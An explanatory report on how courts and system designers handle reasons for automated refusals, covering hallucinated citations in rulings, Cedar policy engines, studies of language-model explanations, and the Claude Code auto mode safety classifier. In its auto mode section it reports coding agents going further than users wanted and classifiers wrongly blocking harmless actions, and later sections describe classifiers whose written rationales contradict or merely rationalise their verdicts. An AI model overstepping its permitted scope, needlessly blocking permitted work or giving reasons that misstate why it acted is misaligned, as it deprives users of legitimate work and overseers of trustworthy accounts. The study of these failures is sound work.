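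The court made no finding that anyone had used AI. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that nobody raised the question in the case, and that Horvath's lawyer thinks carelessness is the more likely cause. The refugee board says it directs its members not to use AI tools when writing decisions.

The Supreme Court of India did make a cautious finding in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026). A customs official in Surat had fined Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. The judges checked the authorities in the official's order themselves. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and others were real but did not support the points he had drawn from them. Justice Datta wrote that this "appears to be a hallucination of AI". The court cancelled the fine and ordered a different officer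 of the same rank to decide the case again.

The Bombay High Court cancelled a Mumbai customs order against Quanta Logistics on 30 October 2026. The company argued that the customs commissioner had used AI without thinking independently, and that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order did not appear in any database, as Joshi (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*. Customs officials had not supplied copies of the judgments when the company asked for them, and in court the department agreed to reconsider the matter. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) notes that the court's order records neither a check of the citations nor an admission that the department had used AI, so both claims remain the company's allegations.

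The Indian and Canadian judges also disagreed about how much a false authority matters. In *Gadiya*, the Supreme Court quoted its own earlier ruling that a decision is void if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters it, whether or not the material affected the result. Justice Grant asked how important the quotation was. If the housing office refused a tenant whose assets plainly exceed the limit, but its letter cited a section of the scheme that does not exist, the Indian approach would probably cancel the refusal, while Justice Grant's might not.

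His approach seems better for a rule engine, because the engine's log can show that the asset rule produced the verdict and that the false citation appeared only in the letter. Justice Grant had no such record of the board member's reasoning, so he couldn't tell whether the quotation had mattered. A judge would have the same problem if an office let a language model write its letters but did not record which rule decided each case.

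Quanta could challenge its order because anyone can search a database for a Supreme Court judgment. *Contestability* contrasts this with a hypothetical customs order based on an unexplained risk score. The importer could not look up the score and would have to ask the authority, which could help only if it had kept the inputs and someone had the power to rerun the calculation.

### Refusing because somebody else objected

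Some refusals rest on another authority's judgment. Before issuing a short-stay visa, an EU country may have to consult other member states, and it must refuse the visa if any of them considers the applicant a threat. A consulted state has seven days to object, and silence counts as no objection.

R.N.N.S., an Egyptian man, applied for a visa to visit his parents-in-law in the Netherlands. K.A., a Syrian woman living in Saudi Arabia, applied to visit her children in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities refused both applications because Hungary had objected to his and Germany to hers. They used a standard form with a single box for a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The box did not identify the objecting state or show which of those threats was the reason for its objection.

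In November 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal must name the state that objected and the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons for the objection "where appropriate" (joined cases C-225/19 and C-226/19). It must also tell the applicant which authority to contact about remedies in that state. Dutch courts could check that the authorities had followed the procedure, including whether Hungary's objection concerned the right person. They could not examine whether the objection was justified, so R.N.N.S. had to challenge it in Hungary.

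The ruling carries over fairly directly to a refusal that rests on an upstream policy layer, one that another organisation operates. Suppose the housing office's agent must query a regional benefits authority before each payment, and that authority's layer returns "deny". Following the visa ruling, the office would tell the tenant that the authority objected because its records show them already receiving rent support at an address in another town, and would explain how to dispute the record. A tenant who has never lived in that town would see that the authority had probably confused them with somebody else.

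The office can't write that letter if the upstream layer returns only "deny". It has to agree with the regional authority in advance that every denial will include a ground and a contact, and it should not treat a bare denial as sufficient reason to refuse anyone. The rule on silence is also worth copying in cases like this one. An EU country that receives no reply may issue the visa, whereas many policy layers deny an action when an upstream check times out. Allowing the action by default would be reckless if the check prevents serious harm, but reasonable for a $900 grant that the office could later recover.

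The analogy is weaker on who reviews the objection. EU law obliges the Netherlands to refuse when Hungary objects, and leaves review of Hungary's security concerns to Hungarian courts. A housing office has usually chosen to rely on the outside verdict and may be free to stop. It should therefore have to defend the substance of the objection, particularly if the upstream operator is a software vendor with no appeal process. Otherwise the tenant could be left in the loan applicant's initial position in *SCHUFA*, where the organisation that refused and the one that produced the score each pointed to the other.

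### Tools that favour one outcome

Adequate reasons also require that different evidence could have produced a different result. *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020) concerned software that made detention much more likely. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whether to keep people it had arrested in detention during their immigration cases. The software assessed whether each person was dangerous or likely to flee. It could originally recommend release, but ICE removed that option in 2017, so it could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor.

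Government data in the case showed that from 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the software rated as low risk. Over roughly the next two years, it released about 3%. In March 2020, a federal judge in New York granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the office was probably detaining almost everyone as a matter of policy when the law required it to assess each person individually.

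Lawyers found this pattern only by comparing thousands of cases, because a single form showing a low risk score and a supervisor's decision to detain looks like an individual judgment. The housing office could create the same problem with a layer that can deny or escalate a flagged claim but never allow it. If tenants give good explanations for shared accounts in 100 escalated cases and officers pay only three of the claims, a letter that invites the next tenant to explain is misleading. The office should count these outcomes itself, because tenants can't see how other cases ended.

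The UK's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should pursue. The tool may also influence officials more subtly. According to training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International and reported by the Guardian in 2024, officials who rejected certain recommendations had to explain why in writing, but they could accept one by clicking a button. Officials therefore write reasons mainly when they disagree with the software, so people harmed by its recommendations are the least likely to find a human explanation in their files.

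Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) lists other Home Office uses of AI, including estimating asylum seekers' ages, summarising their interviews and flagging suspected sham marriages with a red or green light. The digital rights group describes "near total secrecy" and says that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information. That description is too strong to cover everything the department does, since in 2025 it published an evaluation of its interview summaries. The summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed those from the pilot.

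The criticism is more persuasive about individual cases. The MP Pete Wishart, in comments published with the group's findings, objects that the Home Office does not tell asylum applicants when it has used AI in their cases. An applicant who knows that 9% of summaries failed in a pilot still can't tell whether an official relied on a faulty one in their case. British courts have had little opportunity to decide what applicants should be told. In 2020 the Home Office withdrew a tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green partly by nationality, after campaigners sued but before a court ruled.

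### Questions the courts have not answered

The burden of proof is the most pressing problem. In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) observes that Canadian applicants have to show that a tool affected their case, but often can't get the information they need to do so. Karas expects this tension to become the central issue in future litigation. A fairer rule would require the applicant to show only that software contributed a fact, score or warning to the refusal. The operator would then have to show what the software contributed, which it could do easily with a good audit log.

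It is also unclear how far the Canadian cases apply when no officer made the decision. In *Haghshenas*, Justice Brown could point to a visa officer who had decided the case, and the court in *Mehrara* treated the working notes as the officer's private thoughts. Neither reasoning works when a policy layer blocks a payment and no official has opened the file. A court might then examine the score and the rule directly, as the nearest thing to a decision maker's grounds, or it might look only at the refusal letter and ask whether its reasons fit the evidence. The second approach would favour operators whose software produces persuasive letters.

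In the visa ruling, the Court of Justice required governments to give the essence of another state's reasons only "where appropriate", which leaves them some room to protect security information. Fraud teams will want the same protection, and IRCC already uses a similar argument to withhold its keywords. The argument is reasonable for a keyword that would reveal an investigation, but much weaker for a fact about the applicant's own circumstances, such as a bank account number that the tenant wrote on the form.

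## Producing reasons from written rules

A rule engine can supply the record that Justice Grant lacked in the Horvath case, because it can return a verdict with the rules that produced it. But those rules often explain less than a tenant needs, and the engine has no rules to return after a default denial.

### How Cedar reaches a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, developed Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. In AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, a gateway enforces policy. AWS released this policy feature for general use in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

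Each Cedar rule permits or forbids a request based on who is asking, what action they want to take and on which resource, and it can add conditions such as a maximum sum. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule matches it, even if a permit rule also matches. Cedar allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, Cedar denies the request by default. The order of the rules makes no difference.

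AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two example refund rules. One permits refunds under $500, and the other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The table applies them to four requests.

| Refund request | Rules that match | Verdict | Determining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450, 30 days after the order | Permit | Allow | Permit |
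| $450, 100 days after the order | Permit and forbid | Deny | Forbid |
| $600, 30 days after the order | None | Deny | None |
| $600, 100 days after the order | Forbid | Deny | Forbid |

Cedar returns the IDs of the rules that contributed to its decision and lists any evaluation errors separately (Docs.rs, *Struct Diagnostics*). AWS calls these rules "determining policies" in Verified Permissions, another service built on Cedar. That service lists only an ID for each rule, such as "SPEXAMPLEabcdefg111111" (AWS, *DeterminingPolicyItem*), so the operator has to look up the rule and put it into plain language.

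For the $600 refund requested after 100 days, Cedar lists only the 90-day rule, but the refund is also too large for the permit rule. The shop would still refuse it if a manager waived the deadline. Even an accurate list of reasons can therefore omit another obstacle to the refund.

### When no rule matches

For the $600 refund requested after 30 days, the list is empty. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows the error that the agent receives after such a denial, which ends "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". With only two rules, anyone can work out that the amount was too high. It is harder if the housing office puts several conditions into one permit rule, as in this simplified example:

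```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PayRentGrant", resource)
when {
  context.input.tenancyConfirmed &&
  context.input.rentOverdue &&
  context.input.landlordRegistered
};
```

Suppose a tenant has a confirmed tenancy and overdue rent, but the landlord is not on the city's register. The rule doesn't match, so Cedar denies the payment and returns an empty list. It would return the same list if the rent were not overdue, or if all three conditions failed. The tenant can't tell from the list that the payment was denied because the landlord isn't registered.

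A default denial may also come from a configuration error unrelated to the claim. AWS warns that if the gateway lacks certain permissions of its own, AgentCore denies every tool call by default, even where permit rules exist. An office that translated every default denial as "you do not meet the conditions of the scheme" would then give every applicant that reason until someone fixed the configuration.

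Some refusals never produce a verdict. When an agent requests a list of its tools, AgentCore leaves out any tool that the rules would never allow it to call. This is a sensible precaution because the agent can't misuse a tool it can't find. But if someone accidentally deletes the permit rule for rent grants, the list will no longer include a payment tool. The agent may then tell the tenant that the office cannot help, and the log will contain no denied payment. The office therefore needs to check for claims that ended without a payment attempt, as well as for denials.

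The prototype engine in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* returns PROHIBIT when a rule forbids the action and DEFAULT-DENY when no rule permits it, and its audit record includes the matched rule. An operator could therefore send every default denial to a person before anyone writes to the applicant. That person would still have to find the missing condition, because no rule matched.

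### Writing rules that yield reasons

One way to fill the gap is to give each condition its own forbid rule, with a plain-language explanation attached:

```
@reason("The scheme covers only landlords on the city's register.")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PayRentGrant", resource)
unless { context.input.landlordRegistered };
```

If the landlord is not registered, this rule matches and becomes the determining rule. If each condition has its own rule like this, a tenant who fails two conditions will have two rules on the list.

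The office should also keep the original permit rule. If it replaced that rule with a broad permit and relied on the forbid rules to stop bad claims, a blank field could release a payment. According to Cedar's documentation, a rule does not match if the request lacks an attribute that its condition needs. If the landlord field were blank, the forbid rule would not match, and the broad permit would allow the payment. With the original permit rule instead of the broad one, no rule would match, and Cedar would deny the payment by default. The correct reason for that refusal would be that the office lacked a fact about the landlord, not that the landlord was unregistered.

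Writing each condition twice creates a risk that someone later updates only one copy. AWS provides an analysis tool that compares two versions of a rule set and shows whether both allow the same requests. Adding a forbid rule that only restates an existing condition should not change which requests are allowed, so any difference means there is a mistake.

Separate forbid rules suit conditions that every applicant must meet, but not alternatives. If tenants can qualify through either age or disability, a forbid rule for each would require them to meet both conditions.

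The line beginning "@reason" is an annotation, which Cedar stores with the rule but does not use when it evaluates a request. Other policy engines return such text with the refusal. Ping Identity's *Denied Reason* describes an error message that policy authors can write for certain denied searches. In an example from Cerbos, which makes another policy engine, a rule blocks access to documents outside working hours, and the response includes the opening hours, when access resumes and an address for requesting an exception.

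Nothing keeps attached text consistent with the rule. AWS's documentation, for example, describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule permits only refunds under $500. A customer refused a refund of exactly $500 would receive an explanation stating a limit they had met. Fixed text also lacks the applicant's own figures, which the operator has to add from the request.

Another approach leaves the rules alone and computes the smallest change to the facts that would have led to an allow verdict. The office reruns the engine on altered versions of the claim and, among those the engine allows, keeps the one that changes the fewest facts. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 versions, which a computer can check almost instantly. For the tenant above, the search would find that registering the landlord is enough. This approach works for default denials and takes every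 rule into account. But the office must exclude changes that nobody can make, such as a different age, and changes to the request itself, such as applying for a loan instead.

None of these methods covers an allow verdict that disadvantages someone, such as permission for the agent to close an incomplete claim. The deontic prototype could handle such verdicts because it can attach a duty to a permission. In one of its examples, an agent may install software but must notify the head of security by a deadline, and the system raises an alert if the agent misses it. The housing office could permit its agent to close an incomplete claim on condition that the agent tells the tenant which document is missing. Cedar has no built-in equivalent, so an operator using it would have to enforce that duty elsewhere.

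### When a true reason is not enough

An operator may ask a language model to write a refusal letter from the rules and the request. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines cases where several rules would each have blocked the request. In one test case, a family seeks admission to public housing under the rules of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The family has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home suitable for occupancy, and either fact alone bars admission.

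Google's Gemma-4-12B model generated a true explanation, that the family's assets were over the limit, and cited the correct regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the office would still refuse the application because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, would turn the denial into an approval. In symbols, let *x* be the refused application and *D* the rule system's decision. Let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites as reasons, leaving out any that define the request itself. Then the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when there is an application *y* such that

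*D*(*y*) = ALLOW, and *y* matches *x* on every fact outside Δ.

The rules alone determine which explanations pass. Call a set of facts a reason if, given what the person asked for, those facts guarantee a denial whatever the other facts are, and no smaller part of the set would do so. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

Δ ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every reason *R*.

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason. If it cites none from a particular reason, that reason will still force a denial even if the person changes every cited fact. When it cites a fact from each, no reason is guaranteed to still apply after the cited facts change, so some change to them will reverse the denial. Mathematicians call a set that overlaps every set in a collection a hitting set.

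There are two reasons to refuse the HUD family, {assets} and {home ownership}, but the explanation cites only assets. Citing both would show the family a way to qualify.

Giving one reason can be enough if all the reasons for a refusal include the same fact. Suppose that, when a tenancy is unconfirmed, one housing rule blocks payments over $500 and another blocks payments into someone else's account. A tenant whose payment is blocked by both rules can satisfy them by confirming the tenancy.

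### How often language models leave a reason out

To measure how common the failure is, Arunkumar V adapted seven rule systems. Two were Cedar example policies, and two came from Gatekeeper, a tool that checks software configurations. The other three covered US food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid. Each system supplied 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations. One of these models, Qwen3-14B, also extracted the facts each explanation cited as reasons, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

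In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the denials with several reasons. The exception was a Cedar policy, modelled on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role.

When a denial had several reasons, checking whether an explanation named a true one predicted recourse no better than chance. The check scored 0.49 across all 20 models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a denial had only one reason, it scored 0.93 for the smaller models. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% left the person denied.

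Stronger models did much better. The five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of denials that had several reasons. Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, the range was 44% to 97% for those with 27 to 32 billion parameters and 23% to 70% for those with 8 to 21 billion. When four open models reasoned at length before answering, their range rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. The table shows how the average in each group fell as the number of reasons grew, according to Arunkumar V.

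| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Open models reasoning at length | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 cases, but the decline appears in every group. It matters particularly for benefits, where each condition can disqualify an applicant on its own. It also shows a weakness in the American credit rules, whose official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender with six independent grounds for refusal could follow that advice and leave the applicant unaware of two of them.

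Models also seem more likely to give striking reasons than mundane ones. In a separate test with an invented gateway for agents' tool calls, five open models most often mentioned the rule against writing to unknown domains. A model writing for the housing office might similarly mention suspected fraud but not a missing form.

The simplest remedy was to tell the model to name every rule that caused the denial. This raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%, though their explanations became longer and most of the small models cited more irrelevant facts. Asking the model to say what the person should change made almost no difference. Three small models did best when the rule system computed every reason and the prompt listed them all. Their explanations then gave recourse in an average of 95% of cases.

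Recourse validity is a generous standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would lead to approval. Arunkumar V also tested the same three models' advice on exactly what to change, and following it would have led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases. Even when the prompt contained a correct minimum change, the advice worked in only 30% to 69% of cases. An office that already has the right answer from its rule engine would therefore do better to put it into a fixed template. If the office uses a model, it can run the advice in each draft letter through the engine before sending the letter.

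Another language model can check drafts, but only if the operator asks it whether acting on the explanation would work. On that question, the best of three models scored 0.97 at separating good explanations from bad ones, while the weakest scored only 0.67. When the models rated correctness, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations, whether or not the explanations offered recourse. An office with a working rule engine does not need to risk relying on a model's judgment.

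The study drew cases uniformly from all possible combinations of facts, so its figures do not show how often real applicants have several reasons against them. The main measurements depend on a language model to identify the facts each explanation cites, although its labels led to the same verdict as a human's on 95% of a sample of 200 explanations. The study also used simplified rule systems and involved no real applicants. These limits do not affect the argument about overlapping reasons, which anyone can verify from the rules.

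In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the combinations with several reasons left no route to approval when the study treated facts such as citizenship as fixed. A letter in such a case should say plainly that nothing the applicant can change would alter the result. It should still give the facts, because the applicant may be able to show that the office recorded one of them wrongly.

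### What a determining rule cannot show

Some rules depend on a judgment that someone makes before the engine runs. HUD's rule applies to a home "suitable for occupancy", but a rule engine takes only a yes or a no as input. If a family has inherited a house with a collapsed roof and a caseworker enters "yes", the engine will correctly identify home ownership as the reason for refusal. But the family's dispute is with the caseworker's answer, so an adequate letter has to explain why the office considers the house suitable.

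The deontic prototype has a version of this problem. It can prohibit agents from reading health information and apply that rule to any type of record that its domain model classes as health information. The rule doesn't have to list every type, but the matched rule alone doesn't show why a particular record was classed as health information.

A rule may also depend on a model's judgment. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that can permit or forbid a tool call based on a score from a separate safety model. Cedar would apply the threshold consistently, but the tenant would again learn only that a score of, say, 0.83 exceeded the threshold of 0.80.

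Other errors come from the facts the agent supplies. AWS notes that a customer's tier can come from a signed identity token, which the language model cannot alter, while details such as the quantity ordered come from the agent's tool call. The example rule on late refunds also takes the order date from the tool call. Suppose a customer orders something on 3 September and asks for a refund on 1 October. If the agent misreads "3/9" as 9 March, the engine will refuse the refund as more than 90 days late. The refusal will be wrong even though the determining rule is correct. The shop can prevent this error by taking the date from its own order records, and the customer can spot it if the letter includes the date.

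The relevant fact may also lie in an earlier action. AgentCore also supports Dogwood, a separate, Cedar-compatible language whose rules can depend on what happened earlier in a session. One example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved it within the past hour. AgentCore records a blocked action as an error, so a blocked approval would not count. If the housing office required approvals in the same way, a tenant might lose a grant for lack of an approval that the policy layer had blocked. The letter would have to explain the first block, not just the missing approval. InfoQ (2026) reports that the automated analysis available for Cedar is not available for rules of this kind, so the operator has fewer ways to find such problems in advance.

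Finally, an engine can correctly apply a rule that is unlawful. AWS lets operators describe a rule in English, uses a language model to translate it into Cedar, and checks the result mathematically. These checks can detect a rule that permits everything or can never apply, but they can't show whether the law allows a 90-day deadline or a $5,000 asset limit. A rule can also become outdated. Arunkumar V notes that the federal regulations on food assistance lag behind a statute passed in 2025, so an agency that copied them in full could issue refusals that the statute no longer supports.

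An operator can make such errors easier to find by annotating each rule with the legal provision behind it and citing that provision in the refusal. A tenant's adviser could then compare the two and might find that the rule also counts the tenant's car, though the scheme counts only savings. Correcting the rule would help every tenant it had wrongly excluded, including those who never appealed.

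## Producing reasons from a classifier

Unlike a rule engine, a classifier learns its own way of telling cases apart, which may not match any condition in the grant scheme. The housing office may have a good reason to refuse the $900 grant, but it won't find that reason in the classifier's score of 0.83.

### What a classifier leaves behind

A log of the fraud score and the threshold can prove that the policy layer followed its settings, but it can't show which facts raised the score, or even how likely fraud is. A score of 0.83 would mean an 83% chance of fraud only if the model were calibrated, meaning that about 83 of every 100 applicants with that score were fraudulent. In the earlier figures, only 160 of the 454 applicants above the threshold (35%) were fraudulent, so a letter telling the tenant that the office was "83% certain" of fraud would be false.

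A score close to the threshold is weaker still. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a Google classifier that scores text against a written policy, on posts containing slurs. Adding a statement that reclaimed slurs do not break the policy lowered the average score of reclaimed uses by 0.13 and of derogatory uses by 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall of 0.13 changes the label only for posts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63. The tenant's score is only 0.03 above the office's threshold, so a much smaller shift would release the payment even though nothing about the tenant had changed.

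Some classifiers output a single token (the unit of text that a language model generates), such as "yes" for block. This records only the verdict. The operator may be able to log the probability the model assigned to that token, but this has the same limits as other scores.

A classifier built on a language model can also write a rationale, such as "The application gives the same bank account as two others, which suggests a repeat claim by one household under section 4." This kind of output looks most like a reason, and the office can check the account and read section 4. But the rationale alone doesn't show that the model blocked the payment because of the account.

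Past cases can also serve as the record. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system in which each stored case that is similar enough to a new post counts as a vote for its own label. The operator can then show which cases decided the outcome. But a judge who follows a precedent has to explain why the similarity matters, and a similarity measure doesn't provide that explanation. A tenant whose application resembles three fraudulent ones still needs to know what it has in common with them.

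### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a widely used policy layer built around a classifier. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in this mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that first let through low-risk actions, such as reading a file, and a classifier that judges the rest, including most shell commands and web requests. On its first pass, the classifier is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs one token. If that token flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The agent receives the reason with any denial, so it can look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter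 to the user.

Only flagged actions receive written reasoning. If a housing office copied this design and the first pass allowed the office's agent to close a tenant's claim, the classifier would record no reason for the closure.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own comments or the results that its tools return. Anthropic left out the comments so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. In a housing office, if the agent had fetched the tenant's note about the housemates from the file, the same design would keep the note from the classifier, and somebody else would have to consider it.

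According to Anthropic's documentation, denials now name the matched rule in brackets, as in "[Data Exfiltration]", and users can print the rule's full wording. This is much more useful than a score because the user can compare the rule with the blocked command. But the rules are prose that the classifier interprets, so the name is weaker evidence of why the command was blocked than a determining rule from a rule engine. For instance, whether a website counts as "external" depends on how the classifier interprets a written description of the organisation's trusted systems.

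Some blocks have no reason of this kind because the classifier produced no verdict. If the classifier's response is unusable, Claude Code blocks the action, reports that the check returned no usable answer, and leaves the action off its list of recent denials. A housing office with the same fault should tell the tenant that its check failed instead of saying that the application was unsuccessful.

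In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both passes. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real dangerous actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the second pass raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

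Anthropic's August post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives newer figures for how much the classifier catches but no new rate of wrong denials. It reports that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, in a study that also tested human approvals. On a set of synthetic attacks, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Across 253 actions, auto mode failed to block 81.0% of those it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. These rates suggest that an operator can't assume Anthropic's published rates will hold for its own hard cases, though they don't contradict Anthropic's, because the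 tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

### How many denials are wrong

As with the fraud score, many denials can be wrong even when the error rate is low, because the 0.4% is a share of harmless actions, not of denials. Suppose 1 action in 100 is out of bounds. Then 100 of every 10,000 actions should be blocked, and a classifier that misses 17% of them blocks 83. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,900 harmless actions, or about 40, so nearly a third of its 123 denials are wrong.

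This is an illustration, not an estimate for auto mode, because the 1% is an assumption and the two error rates come from different datasets. The result depends heavily on the 1%, as the table shows.

| Actions truly out of bounds | Correct denials in 10,000 actions | Wrong denials | Share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 40 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 830 | 36 | 4% |

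The miss rate matters less. With only 52 test actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but across that range the share of denials that are wrong in the middle row only moves between about 30% and 36%. To reduce wrong denials, an operator needs to lower the error rate on harmless actions. If the operator relied on the first pass alone, with its 8.5% error rate, about 90% of denials would be wrong.

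*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect with a real base rate. The researchers gave four models the social network Bluesky's policy and compared the models' flags with human judgments. Among 1,000 random posts, people judged 2.7% unsafe, and 31% to 55% of flags were correct, depending on the model. Among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, people judged 83.7% unsafe, and 87% or 88% of flags were correct. The models and the policy were the same, but the second set contained far fewer harmless posts to flag by mistake.

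A classifier can give reasons for these mistakes. If it wrote a rationale for each of the 123 denials, about 40 of the rationales would support a wrong result. In one example from *RealGuard* (2026), a safety classifier wrongly labels a response harmless and writes in its audit rationale that the response contains nothing harmful. An auditor who read only the rationale would have no reason to doubt the label.

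Anthropic can tolerate some wrong denials because the agent normally has to retry only once after each. A tenant can't simply retry before an eviction hearing, so the same error rate would do much more harm.

### Whether a rationale matches the verdict

Experiments give several reasons to doubt that a classifier's written rationale explains its verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained safety classifiers on the same 127,465 examples with and without written reasoning. On the main model tested, reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases it finds, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

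Na then had a reasoning classifier write its rationales several times. The majority verdict differed from the original for only 5.08% of inputs. In a probe of the model's internal state, confidence in a harmful verdict was about 0.67 both early in the rationale and at the end. Na concludes that the classifier has effectively decided before it starts writing.

The experiment undermines the idea that making a classifier write reasons will lead it to correct its own mistakes, as it might lead a caseworker to do. But a stable verdict doesn't prove that the rationale is false. A careful official who reconsiders a clear case will also usually reach the same result, and may have had the right reason from the start.

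Anthropic's figures seem to conflict with this, since wrong denials fell sharply when the classifier reasoned on a second pass. But the second pass also dropped the instruction to err on the side of blocking, which could explain part of the drop. The tasks also differ, because labelling a text as harmful usually takes a single judgment, whereas auto mode has to work out what a command does and whether the user authorised it. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that require several steps, and a grant scheme is probably one of them.

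Some classifiers give verdicts that contradict their own rationales. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, and models that block a request after reasoning that the policy permits it. The paper applies two tests that would also suit refusal letters. The rationale must apply the policy correctly, and the verdict must follow from the rationale. A rationale can pass both tests without having caused the verdict, because a model can reach a verdict first and then write a consistent argument for it.

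A stricter test is to change the rule and see whether the verdict changes. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority behind each verdict. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. On the same facts, the model decides first whether this breaches the right to private life and then whether it breaches the ban on torture. A model that applies the provision it names should often reach different answers.

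The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. When the researchers substituted another authority, the verdict changed in 30% to 76.7% of the human rights and US Supreme Court cases and in 43.3% to 50% of the contract cases. In a separate test that replaced only the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the answer changed at most 21.7% of the time, perhaps because the surrounding text already contained the answer.

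Some of the unchanged verdicts were correct, since the same facts can breach two provisions or neither. The researchers therefore looked separately at 12 contract cases in which the right answer did change, and the models' verdicts changed in only 50% to 66.7% of them. The samples are small, with about 30 cases per model in each main comparison, and none of the tasks was a benefit claim. But the gap is wide enough that an office should not treat a correct citation of section 4 as evidence that section 4 decided the case.

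Moderation models may also fail to follow a written policy that conflicts with their training. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, had two small open models judge posts first without a policy, then with one that required a different verdict. The models kept their original verdict in 20% to 49% of these conflicts when the policy was more permissive, and in 33% to 90% when it was more restrictive. Training them further on examples of the new policy sometimes made the problem worse. The models produced only labels, so the study doesn't measure rationales, but it does show that an operator can give a classifier a written rule and still get verdicts that the rule did not determine.

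A long policy can also contain support for either decision. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. In disagreements over rude posts, one model more often cited the definition of rudeness, while another that considered the post safe cited the exceptions. *Policy Over Purpose* similarly found that rationales written under a policy repeated its criteria whichever label the model had chosen. If a housing scheme had a household rule and several exceptions, a model could likewise quote either the rule or an exception to support its decision.

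### What feature attribution adds

If a model produces a score but no written explanation, the office using it can estimate which inputs raised the score, which is called feature attribution. One common method, SHAP, adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much each one changes the score when it is added, and averages those changes for each input.

| Facts in the application | Score |
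|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Recent change of address only | 0.30 |
| Shared bank account only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.83 |

The shared account adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.53 if it comes second, for an average of 0.365. The change of address adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.43 if it comes second, for an average of 0.265. The two averages add up to 0.63, which is the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.83.

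An office that gave the tenant only the largest contribution would mention only the account. But the payment would also have gone through if the tenant had not moved, because the score would then have been 0.40. Attribution shows how much each fact contributed, but it doesn't show whether the outcome depended on that fact.

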